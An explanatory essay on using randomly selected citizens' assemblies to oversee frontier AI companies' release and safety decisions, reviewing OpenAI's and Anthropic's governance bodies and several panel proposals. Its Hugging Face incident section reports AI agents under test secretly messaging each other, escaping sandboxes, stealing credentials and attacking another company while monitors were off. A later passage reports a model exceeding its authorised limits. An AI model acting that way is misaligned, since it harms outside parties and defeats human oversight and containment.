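# Citizens' assemblies as a check on frontier AI companies' release and safety decisions

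## What a citizens' assembly is and why it is proposed as a check on AI companies

A citizens' assembly is a group of ordinary people, chosen by lottery to resemble a population, who hear evidence, deliberate and reach a joint decision or recommendation. Political theorists call selection by lottery sortition. Public authorities convene assemblies on questions that mix facts with hard trade-offs, such as abortion law, climate targets or infrastructure spending. The OECD's *Innovative Citizen Participation and New Democratic Institutions* dates the present wave to the 1980s and describes assemblies that meet for at least one full day, and often many more. By November 2021 the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, had counted almost 600 assemblies, according to DemocracyNext, an organisation that promotes them. These bodies go by many names, and "panel" can refer to any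 of them, whatever its size or lifespan.

People have proposed using citizens' panels to govern artificial intelligence for several years. Landemore, Sorota and Tang made an early case for it in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (2023). Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale and Oxford, has since complained in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that widely read forecasts about AI assume a small number of people will decide for everyone else, and leave out what ordinary people want from the technology. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), she calls for an assembly independent of both the companies and national governments.

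Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Each company decides whether to release a model, to whom, and with which safeguards. Each also writes its own safety framework, a policy on which capabilities count as dangerous and what must be in place before work proceeds. A citizens' assembly might check either the release decisions or the framework. No frontier developer is known to have given a randomly selected panel authority over a release, so most evidence on how one would perform comes from other fields.

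### From invitation to report

*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) describes an assembly that the UK government might convene on the risks of AI persuasion, meaning the use of AI systems to change what people believe or do. The example is in an appendix, and the paper is mainly about a scale of how much power an authority has handed over. Because the assembly is hypothetical, it illustrates a careful design but provides no evidence that the design works.

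Organisers first invite a large random sample of the population. They then draw the members from those who accept, so that the group matches the population on chosen traits. The UK assembly has 100 members, matched on geography, age, gender, education and home ownership. The second draw matters because people who volunteer for days of meetings differ from people who don't. Quotas correct only for the chosen traits, and Ovadya and colleagues concede that 100 seats leave many subgroups without a member. Payment and childcare help bring in people who would otherwise refuse.

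Taiwan took these first steps in 2024. According to Audrey Tang, the country's former digital minister, organisers texted 200,000 random numbers to ask what to do about fraudulent online advertisements made with generative AI. They then chose a group of 447 people that statistically resembled the population.

The next step is to brief the members. In the UK assembly, they have 60 hours together over six full days and four evenings. They hear from specialists in AI development, industrial policy, AI governance and public services, then from interested parties and the government. The process depends heavily on the secretariat, the staff who organise a panel, choose its experts and prepare its evidence. People outside the panel also set its remit, which is the question it must answer and the limits on what it may decide. In the UK example, the organising team sets the initial agenda and the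 government sets conditions on what the members can propose.

Members talk mostly in small groups. Independent facilitators mix the groups between sessions and periodically bring everyone together. In Taiwan, software did some of the facilitation. Tang describes 44 online tables of ten people, where an AI system showed transcripts, encouraged quiet people to speak and limited interruptions to five seconds. A table could put forward an idea only if everyone there could live with it, which filtered out the most drastic proposals.

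The members then draft recommendations. In the UK design, the government and interested parties comment on the drafts, so members can fix unworkable proposals before committing to them. The government can also use this stage to talk members out of proposals it finds inconvenient. Rules for the final vote vary; DemocracyNext favours requiring a supermajority. The assembly publishes a report giving reasons for its recommendations. The UK government has promised in advance to respond publicly and present the recommendations to parliament, but has not promised to follow them. An independent body later reports on what the government has carried out.

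### Polls, referendums, stakeholder forums and juries

An opinion poll also samples the population and costs far less, but it records what people think on the day the pollster reaches them. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls from 2026 in which between 55% and 77% of American adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. Each pollster worded the question differently, which probably explains part of the 22-point spread. Even unanimous agreement that AI is moving too fast would not settle whether to release a particular model with particular safeguards. An assembly can put that question to people who have had time to learn what it involves.

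A referendum gives everybody a vote, but most voters have little time to prepare for it. The AI & Democracy Foundation, which advises AI companies and governments and to which Ovadya belongs, points out in its *Frequently asked questions* that a smaller group lets organisers spend much more on each participant, sometimes paying for over forty hours of their time. The disadvantage is that almost nobody bound or influenced by an assembly takes part in it, whereas even the losing side in a referendum had a vote.

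A stakeholder forum is made up of organisations with an interest in the outcome. Seger, Ovadya and colleagues give the example of the Partnership on AI, a coalition of academic, civil society, industry and media organisations, in *Democratising AI* (2023). They also warn that when participants select themselves, the result has only a weak claim to democratic legitimacy. A citizens' assembly hears the same organisations as witnesses but leaves the vote to members who do not represent them.

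A trial jury resembles a citizens' assembly more closely, since courts also summon people at random and ask them to weigh evidence from opposing sides. But a jury usually settles a question of fact about one case, such as guilt, under law that a judge explains. Lawyers can have some jurors removed, and the verdict takes effect. Assemblies mostly consider open questions about what ought to happen, and an authority can reject their recommendations. A release decision falls between the two, because it is a single case with something close to a yes-or-no answer, but a panel would have no settled body of law to apply.

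### The argument for a panel

The case for putting such a body between a frontier developer and its release decisions rests on four premises.

1. Release decisions impose risks on people who did not consent to them.
2. The people who make those decisions gain from speed.
3. Members chosen by lottery hold no stake in the company and seek no re-election.
4. Informed deliberation yields judgments that others have reason to accept.

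The claims about who gains from speed and who holds a stake are empirical, while those about consent and deliberation are each partly empirical and partly moral.

Recent events support the claim that AI companies' decisions put outsiders at risk. Hendrix reports that AI agents operated by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta intruded on other organisations' systems in 2026. Eunews' *AI, Europe Must Build the Other Road* (2026) describes one case in which OpenAI models under test broke out of their environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A check on release alone would have come too late, so a panel's remit would have to include the rules for testing as well. The gravest risks remain forecasts, though Anthropic itself warns investors of possible "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings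 Until Congress Acts*, which cites a Reuters account of the company's draft share prospectus.

The moral part of the argument is that people who bear a risk have a claim to a say in it. That cannot hold for every risk, or drivers would have to consult everyone they might endanger. Ovadya and colleagues limit the claim to decisions that affect third parties, that those parties cannot reasonably opt out of, and that are important enough to justify consulting them. They include decisions about the safety thresholds a model must meet before release among the plausible candidates.

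Spending commitments are the plainest evidence that developers gain from speed. Anthropic has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing over the coming decade, about 80% of it non-cancellable, and a Common Dreams column argues that such commitments discourage any pause. The column opposes the company's share offering and relies on press accounts of an unpublished document, so the figures are provisional. The Business Times' *If AI has a one-in-five chance of destroying us* claims that nine of the 12 leading AI companies set thresholds for caution and then moved them as competition increased. If a comparison of the companies' own documents confirms this, it would be more direct evidence than the spending.

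Insiders give a more mixed picture. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after working there and at OpenAI, accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". But he also told Axios, according to Eunews, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its rivals. He worried instead that a race puts pressure on teams to skip steps in oversight. Days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace, and the heads of rival companies backed him. Executives who gain from speed evidently do not want it regardless of the risk. They also stand to lose from a disaster, but that may not be enough to prevent one. Seger and colleagues attribute the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010 largely to cost-cutting at BP, a company that had every reason to avoid a spill. The argument for a panel requires only that the people weighing a delay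 inside a company feel its drawbacks directly, while most of the people it would protect are outside the company.

The AI & Democracy Foundation observes that people chosen by lottery have no donors, no re-election to worry about and no partisan base to please, and it thinks panels are most valuable where existing power-holders have dangerous conflicts of interest. A panel of 100 would still probably include people with a stake in the outcome, such as those whose pensions hold technology shares and those who fear that AI will take their jobs. But a well-run lottery keeps any one interest from filling the panel with its supporters, and makes it hard for a company to know in advance whom to influence. Selection by lottery also removes a safeguard, because voters can't dismiss panel members who decide badly and have since gone home, as they can politicians. This is one source of a long dispute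 about whether unelected panels should hold authority at all.

The case for deliberation rests partly on the factual claim that lay people, once briefed, reach sensible judgments on technical matters. The foundation says that they have a good record, and points to processes run by Sciencewise, a publicly funded British body. In 1976, a review board of residents in Cambridge, Massachusetts, including a nurse, a nun and an engineer, spent months hearing evidence on recombinant DNA research. According to Observer's *When the Future Came to City Hall* (2026), the board recommended safeguards close to those that scientists had drawn up themselves. The city appointed the board rather than choosing it by lottery, so the case is evidence about lay judgment but not about sortition. Agreement with the scientists is also a fairly weak test, because it suggests that the residents understood the matter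 but doesn't show whether they added anything.

Seger and colleagues say that democratic processes aim at legitimacy, by which they mean acceptance that a decision was fair and well considered, even among people who think it wrong. Someone outside the assembly can reason that people much like her, with no commercial interest in the outcome, heard the evidence and came to this view. That gives her some reason to accept it, though hardly a conclusive one, and none if she has never heard of the assembly. Even the hypothetical UK assembly, which has a publicity campaign, is assumed to have low public awareness. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* more broadly questions the focus on sortition and deliberation, and urges researchers to study the enduring publics that shape collective behaviour instead.

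### The rival views

If outsiders bear the risk and insiders gain from haste, that is a reason not to leave the decision to the company alone, but it supports a government regulator just as well as a citizens' panel. Only the claims about disinterest and deliberation favour choosing people by lottery, and three other positions have substantial backing. The first is that elected legislatures and the regulators they create should decide. A former Unesco official argues this in The Business Times' *Big Tech should not get to decide unilaterally which AI risks the public will bear*, published after the US midterm elections of November 2026, and calls assessing society's risks the proper responsibility of elected officials. The second is that technical experts should decide, because they can understand what a model is able to do. The third is that companies should keep control of releases but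 pay for the harm they cause. US senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, for instance, would classify AI systems as products so that injured people could sue more easily.

AI regulation is popular but hard to pass into law. Social Europe's *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* reports on a spring 2024 survey in which majorities in all 11 countries wanted an independent authority over generative AI, from around 60% in Italy and South Korea to more than 80% in the United Kingdom. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin calculates that overriding a presidential veto would take 67 votes in the US Senate, where the Democrats will hold 56 seats, and 290 in the House, where they will hold at least 250. Ovadya and colleagues argue that AI companies need democratic processes of their own, and not only regulation, because governments move too slowly and the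 companies operate across borders. This argument supports panels that companies set up voluntarily, but a panel with statutory power over an unwilling company would need the same votes as a regulator.

Experts also have more public trust. *Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026) cites a survey in which Americans preferred independent experts to both the federal government and industry on AI guardrails. Advocates of panels mostly respond that specialists and citizens should decide different questions. Specialists should judge how likely a model is to help someone build a weapon, but their technical training gives them no special authority on how much of that risk to accept in return for faster medical research. The AI & Democracy Foundation admits that the two kinds of question are hard to separate neatly in practice. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, an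 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes that assemblies set values beforehand and review conduct afterwards, while specialists diagnose technical incidents.

Liability law already exists and needs no new institution. But as the Common Dreams column argues, it assumes someone can pay for the harm afterward, which is untrue of a catastrophe, and limited liability caps what shareholders can lose. For smaller harms, such as the cost to a firm of cleaning up after an intrusion, a lawsuit may well be cheaper, and an assembly of 100 people meeting for 60 hours would be a poor substitute.

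## Who decides on release and safety rules today

OpenAI and Anthropic leave most release decisions to their own staff and executives. Each has also set up a body meant to put safety ahead of profit. A committee of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI can halt a release. A trust elects most of Anthropic's board but has no vote on individual models.

### From test results to a release

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, staff test what a new model can do in the fields it treats as most dangerous, which are biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI research itself. They compare the results with two capability thresholds, High and Critical, which are levels of dangerous ability at which stricter safeguards are due. An internal Safety Advisory Group is responsible for judging whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether its safeguards are sufficient, as Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition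 critical of OpenAI's corporate changes, points out. The chief executive, or someone he designates, then decides whether to accept the group's advice. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can demand further safeguards or stop the release.

Until February 2026, Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, left the decision to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, who had to share their reasoning with the board and the trust before going ahead. That month Anthropic reorganised the policy around documents called Risk Reports and Frontier Safety Roadmaps. The board's safety and risk committee had two members when Anthropic filed for its share offering. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, which carries a Reuters account of the filing, names them as Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

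Much of the safety work happens before any director sees a result, and executives can influence all of it. They set the launch date, which limits how long testers have, and they control the testers' budget and careers. Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, feared that teams would skip steps at this stage. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, urges investors to test whether the authority to pause a release would hold if the company missed a revenue target.

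Investors have pressed OpenAI hardest over who controls it. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI drops 'safely' from mission as new structure tests AI's loyalties*, OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in late 2024 on the condition that the money would become debt unless the company converted to a more traditional for-profit form. It converted a year later.

In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* recounts how Microsoft, venture capitalists and staff who held valuable equity campaigned for his return. He was back within five days, and two of the directors who had dismissed him resigned. The board had the legal right to dismiss him, but it could not run the company without the people who objected. A citizens' panel with a veto over releases might face a similar campaign, though blocking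 one model would threaten investors less than removing a chief executive.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. In October 2025 it turned the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must consider a stated public purpose as well as shareholders' returns. The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to object in exchange for 20 concessions.

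Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) sets out the main terms. On safety and security issues, OpenAI's directors must consider only the company's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and not shareholders' financial interests. The mission has no such priority on other matters, such as lobbying. Only the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, can appoint the company's directors. It can also dismiss them, as can shareholders by a two-thirds vote, though shareholders cannot remove more than a third of the board in any 12 months.

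The Safety and Security Committee is part of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can halt a release even when the model meets the framework's standards. This formal power is broad, but OpenAI has not published the September 2024 document that apparently defines it. It also has not said publicly which decisions count as "safety and security", so outsiders cannot tell whether the committee must approve, for example, a risky test of an unreleased model.

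The best evidence that the committee uses its power is the May 2026 testimony of its chair, Zico Kolter, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. Not For Private Gain reports that Kolter said the committee had formally requested a delay twice, that its requests for more data had held up other models, and that nobody had pushed back. This suggests that the committee is not purely decorative. The lack of pushback could mean that OpenAI's executives respect the committee, or that it has only asked for delays they could easily accept. We can't tell which without knowing which models it held up and for how long.

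Critics have focused on who sits on the Foundation's board. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a hostile review of the first year under the agreements, counts 11 directors, nine of whom also sit on the company's board. These nine have duties to both the charitable mission and a business with investors. Some also have commercial ties to OpenAI. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs Sierra, a software company that partners with OpenAI. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run companies that are large enough OpenAI customers to be profiled on its website.

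The Foundation also gains financially when OpenAI grows. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reports the value of its interests at the end of 2025, including $26.8 billion in rights to further shares. Not For Private Gain explains that the Foundation receives extra shares if the company's share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years, and warns that this could bias the committee towards speed. The directors have a legal duty to ignore this financial interest in safety decisions, but it is harder to verify that they do so than to verify that no such interest exists.

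Not For Private Gain also alleges that the committee lacks the staff to do its job. All its members are part-time directors, and the coalition found no public evidence that the Foundation employed anyone to help them oversee the company, although it had hired people to run its grants. Taylor did little to reassure the critics when he testified in the Musk case, describing the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization". However, the staffing allegation rests on a lack of public evidence, and the agreement that requires the company to supply staff and resources is unpublished. OpenAI could settle the matter by saying how many people work for the committee.

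OpenAI gives a more favourable account. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board. He led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems in line with human interests. He joined the Safety and Security Committee and will attend the company's board meetings only as a non-voting observer. The Foundation describes him as an independent voice willing to challenge prevailing assumptions, and says the committee's authority covers safety practices across all of OpenAI. His appointment also met a late October deadline in the agreements for adding a second director who sat only on the nonprofit's board. Christiano has worked on testing frontier models for the US government, so the committee now has at least one more member who can question OpenAI's staff on technical detail.

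The agreements also require the company to publish a yearly report on its progress towards the mission. The first was due around the end of October 2026 and had not appeared when Not For Private Gain wrote in September. The coalition wants OpenAI to disclose when the committee has delayed models, and to confirm that the committee's rights would survive the stock-market listing the company reportedly plans for 2027 or sooner.

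### The Hugging Face incident

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 began with decisions that OpenAI's staff made long before a release. They were testing models' hacking skills in environments that were supposed to be sealed off from the internet and from each other. Not For Private Gain reconstructs the events from OpenAI's disclosures, an outside investigation and press reports. In May, a team noticed that agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) were leaving each other messages on an improvised board. On 27 June, the company's responders linked suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July, the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed the tests three days later.

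The agents then escaped again. About 700 of some 1,200 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, running code on its servers, stealing credentials and copying private files. OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own models were responsible. It had not been running the monitors that read its models' reasoning during these tests.

Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee heard about the earlier escapes. The company has said the committee will oversee the investigation, which is useful but comes after the damage. Staff made the decisions that mattered, whether to stop a test and when to restart it, within days. A body that reviews models shortly before launch could easily have missed all of those decisions.

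According to *OpenAI Report Card*, California's attorney general is investigating the Hugging Face attack, and in October the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, demanded documents on safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation too, but its directors may weigh profit even in safety decisions. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that this legal form lets directors pursue stockholders' financial interests alongside the company's mission and the interests of the people it affects. When Anthropic announced the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023, it argued that the freedom to balance these interests was not enough, because directors would still answer only to stockholders. It intended the Trust to make most directors accountable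 to someone besides stockholders.

The trustees use the Trust's single share to elect and remove directors. They cannot sell the share, and it carries no right to profits. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) counts four of the seven board seats as the Trust's, but the Trust has less control over the fourth. According to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, the Trust elects three directors outright and the other shareholders elect three. The Trust nominates the seventh, who could break a tie, but cannot appoint or remove that person without the consent of the board's nominating committee. HeadTopics expects the founders to control that committee.

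Stock-exchange rules normally require independent directors to handle nominations. Anthropic is exempt because the Trust's power over its board makes it a "controlled company", and it has used the exemption to put its president and co-founder, Daniela Amodei, on the nominating committee, as KSL reports. In a dispute over safety, the founders could therefore block a seventh director who favoured delay. They could not choose their own candidate without the Trust's nomination, so a serious disagreement would most likely leave the seat empty and the board split three to three.

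Even a secure majority would give the Trust only indirect influence over a release. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that the prospectus gives the trustees no power to dismiss the chief executive, so they would have to elect directors willing to do it. Electing directors can shape a company over years, but it is a slow way to influence a launch planned for next month. The trustees can also advise the board and management, who may ignore them.

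When Anthropic announced its latest trustee, former US Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke, it named the other three as Richard Fontaine, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Neil Buddy Shah, who chairs the Trust and comes from global health. The company lists their combined experience as global health, national security, law, policy and economics. The Trust was designed for five members, and the first five included Christiano, who left in 2024 and is now on OpenAI's committee. The blogger thezvi concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the Trust looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety. Technical knowledge may matter less for choosing directors than for judging a model's test results, but trustees without it depend more on what the company tells them.

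#### Whether stockholders can override the Trust

Anthropic has always acknowledged that a large enough supermajority of stockholders can change the Trust without the trustees' agreement. In its 2023 announcement, Anthropic called these provisions a "failsafe" and said the required majority would rise as the Trust gained power. It defended them by saying that the Trust was an experiment and might need correcting. The essay *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that the company had published too few details for anyone to know whether the trustees could do something that stockholders disliked.

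The critic later obtained the company's charter from the state of Delaware. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* reports that amending the charter to alter the Trust required approval from at least 75% of the board and a supermajority of stockholders. On the planned board of five, with three Trust directors, that meant four votes, so at least two Trust directors would have had to agree. Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, in an automated check of the charter, puts the stockholder threshold at 85% of voting power from a year after the Trust gained its full rights. These figures suggest better protection than the critic had feared, but they predate the stock-market listing, and the separate agreement that governs the Trust was still unpublished when the critic wrote.

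Anthropic's listing has changed who could challenge the Trust. A company owned by the seven co-founders now holds one share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, however many shares the public buys. Other employees have a special class of shares that vote on certain matters. Thezvi reads the prospectus to mean that founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. Outside investors seem unable to do so alone, and Amazon and Google hold shares with no general voting rights, so the Trust is fairly well protected from investors but much less so from the people who run the company.

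#### What the listing does to the founders' incentives

The founders may want to protect the mission more than most shareholders would. They have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and a structure that leaves them in charge could make a costly delay easier. But they also have a lot of money at stake. Each co-founder holds more than 241 million shares, worth about $20 billion at the offer price of $83, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*.

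The Tech Portal puts Anthropic's commitments at about $895 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Of this, $69.8 billion is due within 12 months, slightly more than a year's revenue at the rate of the third quarter of 2026. But Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments before the offering raised tens of billions more, so it could afford to hold back a model for several months. A longer or repeated delay would be harder, because its spending plans are based on rapid growth.

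### Rewriting the rules and applying them in 2026

A company can avoid breaking its safety rules by changing them. Anthropic's February rewrite dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The old pledge would have mattered most in that situation, when pausing could let a competitor get ahead, though there is a serious argument that one company's pause may then do little else. Under the previous version of the policy, management proposed changes and the board approved them after consulting the Trust, without needing the agreement of anyone independent of the company.

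Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since made promises that are hard to reconcile with the new policy. The Hindustan Times article *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* quotes his statement on the day of the listing that Anthropic would pace its training and releases, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident of safety. He made no exception for competition. According to thezvi's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators, outside testers with continuing access to its systems, but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too.

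In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with California's AI safety law and the European Union's code of practice. Its older Preparedness Framework remains in force. Not For Private Gain calls the new framework a watered-down version of the older one. The new framework omits the commitment to stop development when a model reaches the Critical level, and it mostly covers models that OpenAI releases to outsiders, whereas the older one also covers models used internally. OpenAI can be penalized under California law for breaking the new framework, but on the critics' account the law doesn't cover the company's strictest promises, which appear only in the older one.

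In August, when GPT-6 Astra approached the Critical level for hacking, OpenAI paused some of the model's training and testing. On 18 August it announced new safeguards and said that it would update the Preparedness Framework, and ten days later it restarted its largest training run. It then classed Astra as Critical, its first model at that level for hacking, and began releasing it on 3 September. The framework dated from April 2025 and contained no safeguards for Critical models, because OpenAI had intended to write them before any model reached that level. Not For Private Gain found that OpenAI had still not written them when it classified Astra, and complained that the company was improvising.

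OpenAI restricted the release, and Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get the full hacking abilities. The decision may well have been reasonable, and the pause shows that the threshold had some effect. But the company decided what counted as safe enough when the product was already finished and it knew which model would have to pass, which is what writing a rule in advance is supposed to prevent.

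Later in September, by contrast, OpenAI dropped plans to release a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, to the public in October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). In the tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do. This decision came months after Kolter's testimony, so it is separate from the two delays he described. It is the clearest recent case of a developer giving up a commercial launch because of its own tests, and it is evidence against the claim that internal checks never work. But the same company had resumed testing in July after its agents crashed a server. Internal checks can evidently lead a company either to stop or to continue, and outsiders have little way to predict which.

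### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

None of the other three large American developers is known to have a body like OpenAI's committee or Anthropic's Trust. Google DeepMind, which is part of Alphabet, publishes a Frontier Safety Framework, but its managers answer to Alphabet's executives and board. Alphabet's two founders hold a majority of the shareholder votes.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, likewise controls a majority of the company's votes. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* recalls that Meta for years resisted shareholders who tried to raise children's safety at annual meetings. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve those concerns. The dispute shows how little ordinary shareholders can do when one person has most of the votes, though it was about social media rather than frontier AI. SpaceX now owns xAI, as Tom's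 Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO* notes, and SpaceX's share offering concentrated power in Elon Musk's hands.

At most of these companies, as far as an outsider can tell, only the parent company's founders, if anyone, could overrule the chief executive on a release. OpenAI and Anthropic have gone further than their rivals in setting up such checks, which is partly why their arrangements attract so much more criticism.

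### Who chooses the overseers

Companies choose the people who check these decisions, either directly or through earlier appointees. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group consists of insiders. The members of its Safety and Security Committee come from the Foundation's board, where nine of the 11 directors also help run the company. Anthropic's board chose the first trustees after a year-long search. The trustees now choose their successors, in Anthropic's words, "in consultation with the company". The founders also have a say over the director who could decide a split vote.

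Outside authorities have some influence. The attorneys general forced OpenAI to accept a second director with no seat on the company's board, and they can act if the Foundation's directors neglect their duties. But they did not choose Christiano, and no outside authority chooses Anthropic's trustees.

An advantage of appointment is that a company can look for people who understand the technology and have run large institutions. The people it appoints aren't always allies. OpenAI's Foundation chose Christiano, who has a long record of warning about catastrophic risks from AI. But it chose him two months after the Hugging Face attack, with a legal deadline six weeks away. Under less pressure, a board that expects a candidate to block its releases can appoint someone else.

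## Proposals for citizen panels over frontier AI

Several proposals would choose the people who oversee frontier AI by lottery instead of letting the companies choose them. They come from academics, campaigners and professional organisers of citizens' assemblies, and most have not been put into practice. They differ on who should convene a panel, who should sit on it, what it should decide, how much force its decisions should have and how it should stay independent.

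### A council that picks constitutions for federal suppliers

Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, has produced the most detailed design. It concerns constitutions, the documents that set out the values and rules developers train a model to follow. Developers write these themselves. Landemore points out that a small team inside Anthropic wrote the January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, with input from a few outside experts and the model itself.

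*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a People's AI Constitution Council of 100 members, representative of the US population. They would serve for two years, after a three-month briefing on the fundamentals of AI and then on current thinking about constitutions. By contrast, Ovadya and colleagues allow their hypothetical UK assembly 60 hours for all its work.

The Council would choose three constitutions from outside submissions rather than draft its own. Frontier developers, nonprofit and university research groups, and any member of the public who collected 100,000 electronic signatures could submit candidates. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, would check submissions for missing essential parts and undue risks, and evaluate how models trained on each constitution behaved. The Council's choices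 would stand for two years, but CAISI could call the members back earlier if new capabilities made a constitution inadequate. The next Council could keep, amend or replace these constitutions.

The Council's power would come from federal purchasing. To win government contracts that require an approved constitution, a developer would have to train its models on one of the three. It could also forgo those contracts, or train other models differently for other customers. Frazier expects few developers to turn down the business, and he thinks large firms and nonprofits would come to prefer models that met the federal standard.

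The US government already uses its position as a customer to influence the rules that models follow, sometimes to push for less caution. One Project's *How to Make AI Serve the Public* notes that the Department of War designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk for refusing to remove safety guardrails, but accepted nearly identical terms from a competitor. Frazier's Council would take some of this influence away from the sitting administration, which is part of the design's appeal but also a reason to expect an administration to resist it.

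The Council's independence looks weaker than its purchasing power. Experts from government and industry would compile the training materials, and CAISI would probably vet them. CAISI belongs to the executive branch, so an administration could influence what the members learned, which constitutions reached them and when they had to reconsider. Frazier does not say who would run the lottery or employ the Council's staff. Developers could also submit the constitutions they already use, and a company whose document made the final three would not have to change anything. Outsiders could compete with the companies by collecting 100,000 signatures, though this would be difficult without an organisation behind them.

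A constitution also covers only part of what makes a release dangerous. OpenAI could use an approved constitution to train a model as capable of hacking as GPT-6 Astra, and the Council would have no say in how the company tested the model or whether its hacking abilities made it too dangerous to release.

### Assemblies with binding authority

One Project, co-founded by Justin Rosenstein, who also co-founded the software company Asana, proposes a Global AI Assembly (GAIA) through which citizens would set limits for the whole industry. It would have two main parts. Citizens' assemblies would set goals for AI and "red lines", such as which risks are unacceptable and which safeguards are compulsory. A technical standards body, staffed by experts and accountable to the assemblies, would turn these decisions into enforceable standards. Further assemblies in cities and states would deal with local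 matters, such as how a city uses AI in its public services, and pass their conclusions upwards.

GAIA is modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites around the world. Like the IAEA, it would govern itself but be tied to international treaties. One Project also wants to prevent any single powerful country from blocking it. Copying the IAEA would not be enough for that, because the agency reports serious breaches to the UN Security Council, where any of five countries can veto a response.

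Existing governments would do most of the enforcing. They could restrict the supply of advanced chips, apply laws such as the European Union's AI Act, or attach conditions to subsidies. One Project adds lawsuits, local agreements over data centres, and a public stake in the largest AI companies that carries governing power. It thinks the public is most likely to obtain such a stake when a company needs a bailout in a crisis. One Project admits that no single tool is sufficient and relies on combining them. But different authorities control these tools, so a red line would restrain a company only where some government, court or shareholder chose to act on it.

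One Project would also have the assembly set the mandate and leave others to carry it out. It says the assembly would not approve individual classified operations, just as Congress does not approve individual military missions. If the same division applied to releases, citizens would write the standards for deployment and the experts on the technical body would decide whether a given model met them, which is the decision that matters most to a company waiting to launch. One Project says these experts would be accountable to the assemblies, but does not explain how an assembly would overrule them if they wrote a weak standard or applied a strong one leniently.

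Pull the Plug, a British campaign, wants the UK government to fund binding citizens' assemblies on AI and implement their decisions. This goes well beyond the hypothetical UK assembly of Ovadya and colleagues, which can only advise. The government could convene and pay for such an assembly without waiting for other countries, but its promise to implement the decisions would bind ministers, not developers. To impose those decisions on a company, ministers would need an existing legal power or a new Act, which Parliament could vote down. Britain could also control what American developers sell in the UK much more easily than what they train or release elsewhere.

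Public support for binding panels is harder to establish than One Project suggests. It cites polling by Blue Rose Research in which 66% of Americans supported citizen panels "helping set AI rules", but people who support that may not want a panel to make the final decision. One Project also describes the recommendations of France's citizens' convention on climate as binding. Antoine Vergne, in *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, is just as enthusiastic about the convention, but by his count policymakers have implemented a little over 60% of its 149 proposals, so the proposals were evidently not binding.

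### Global assemblies without courts behind them

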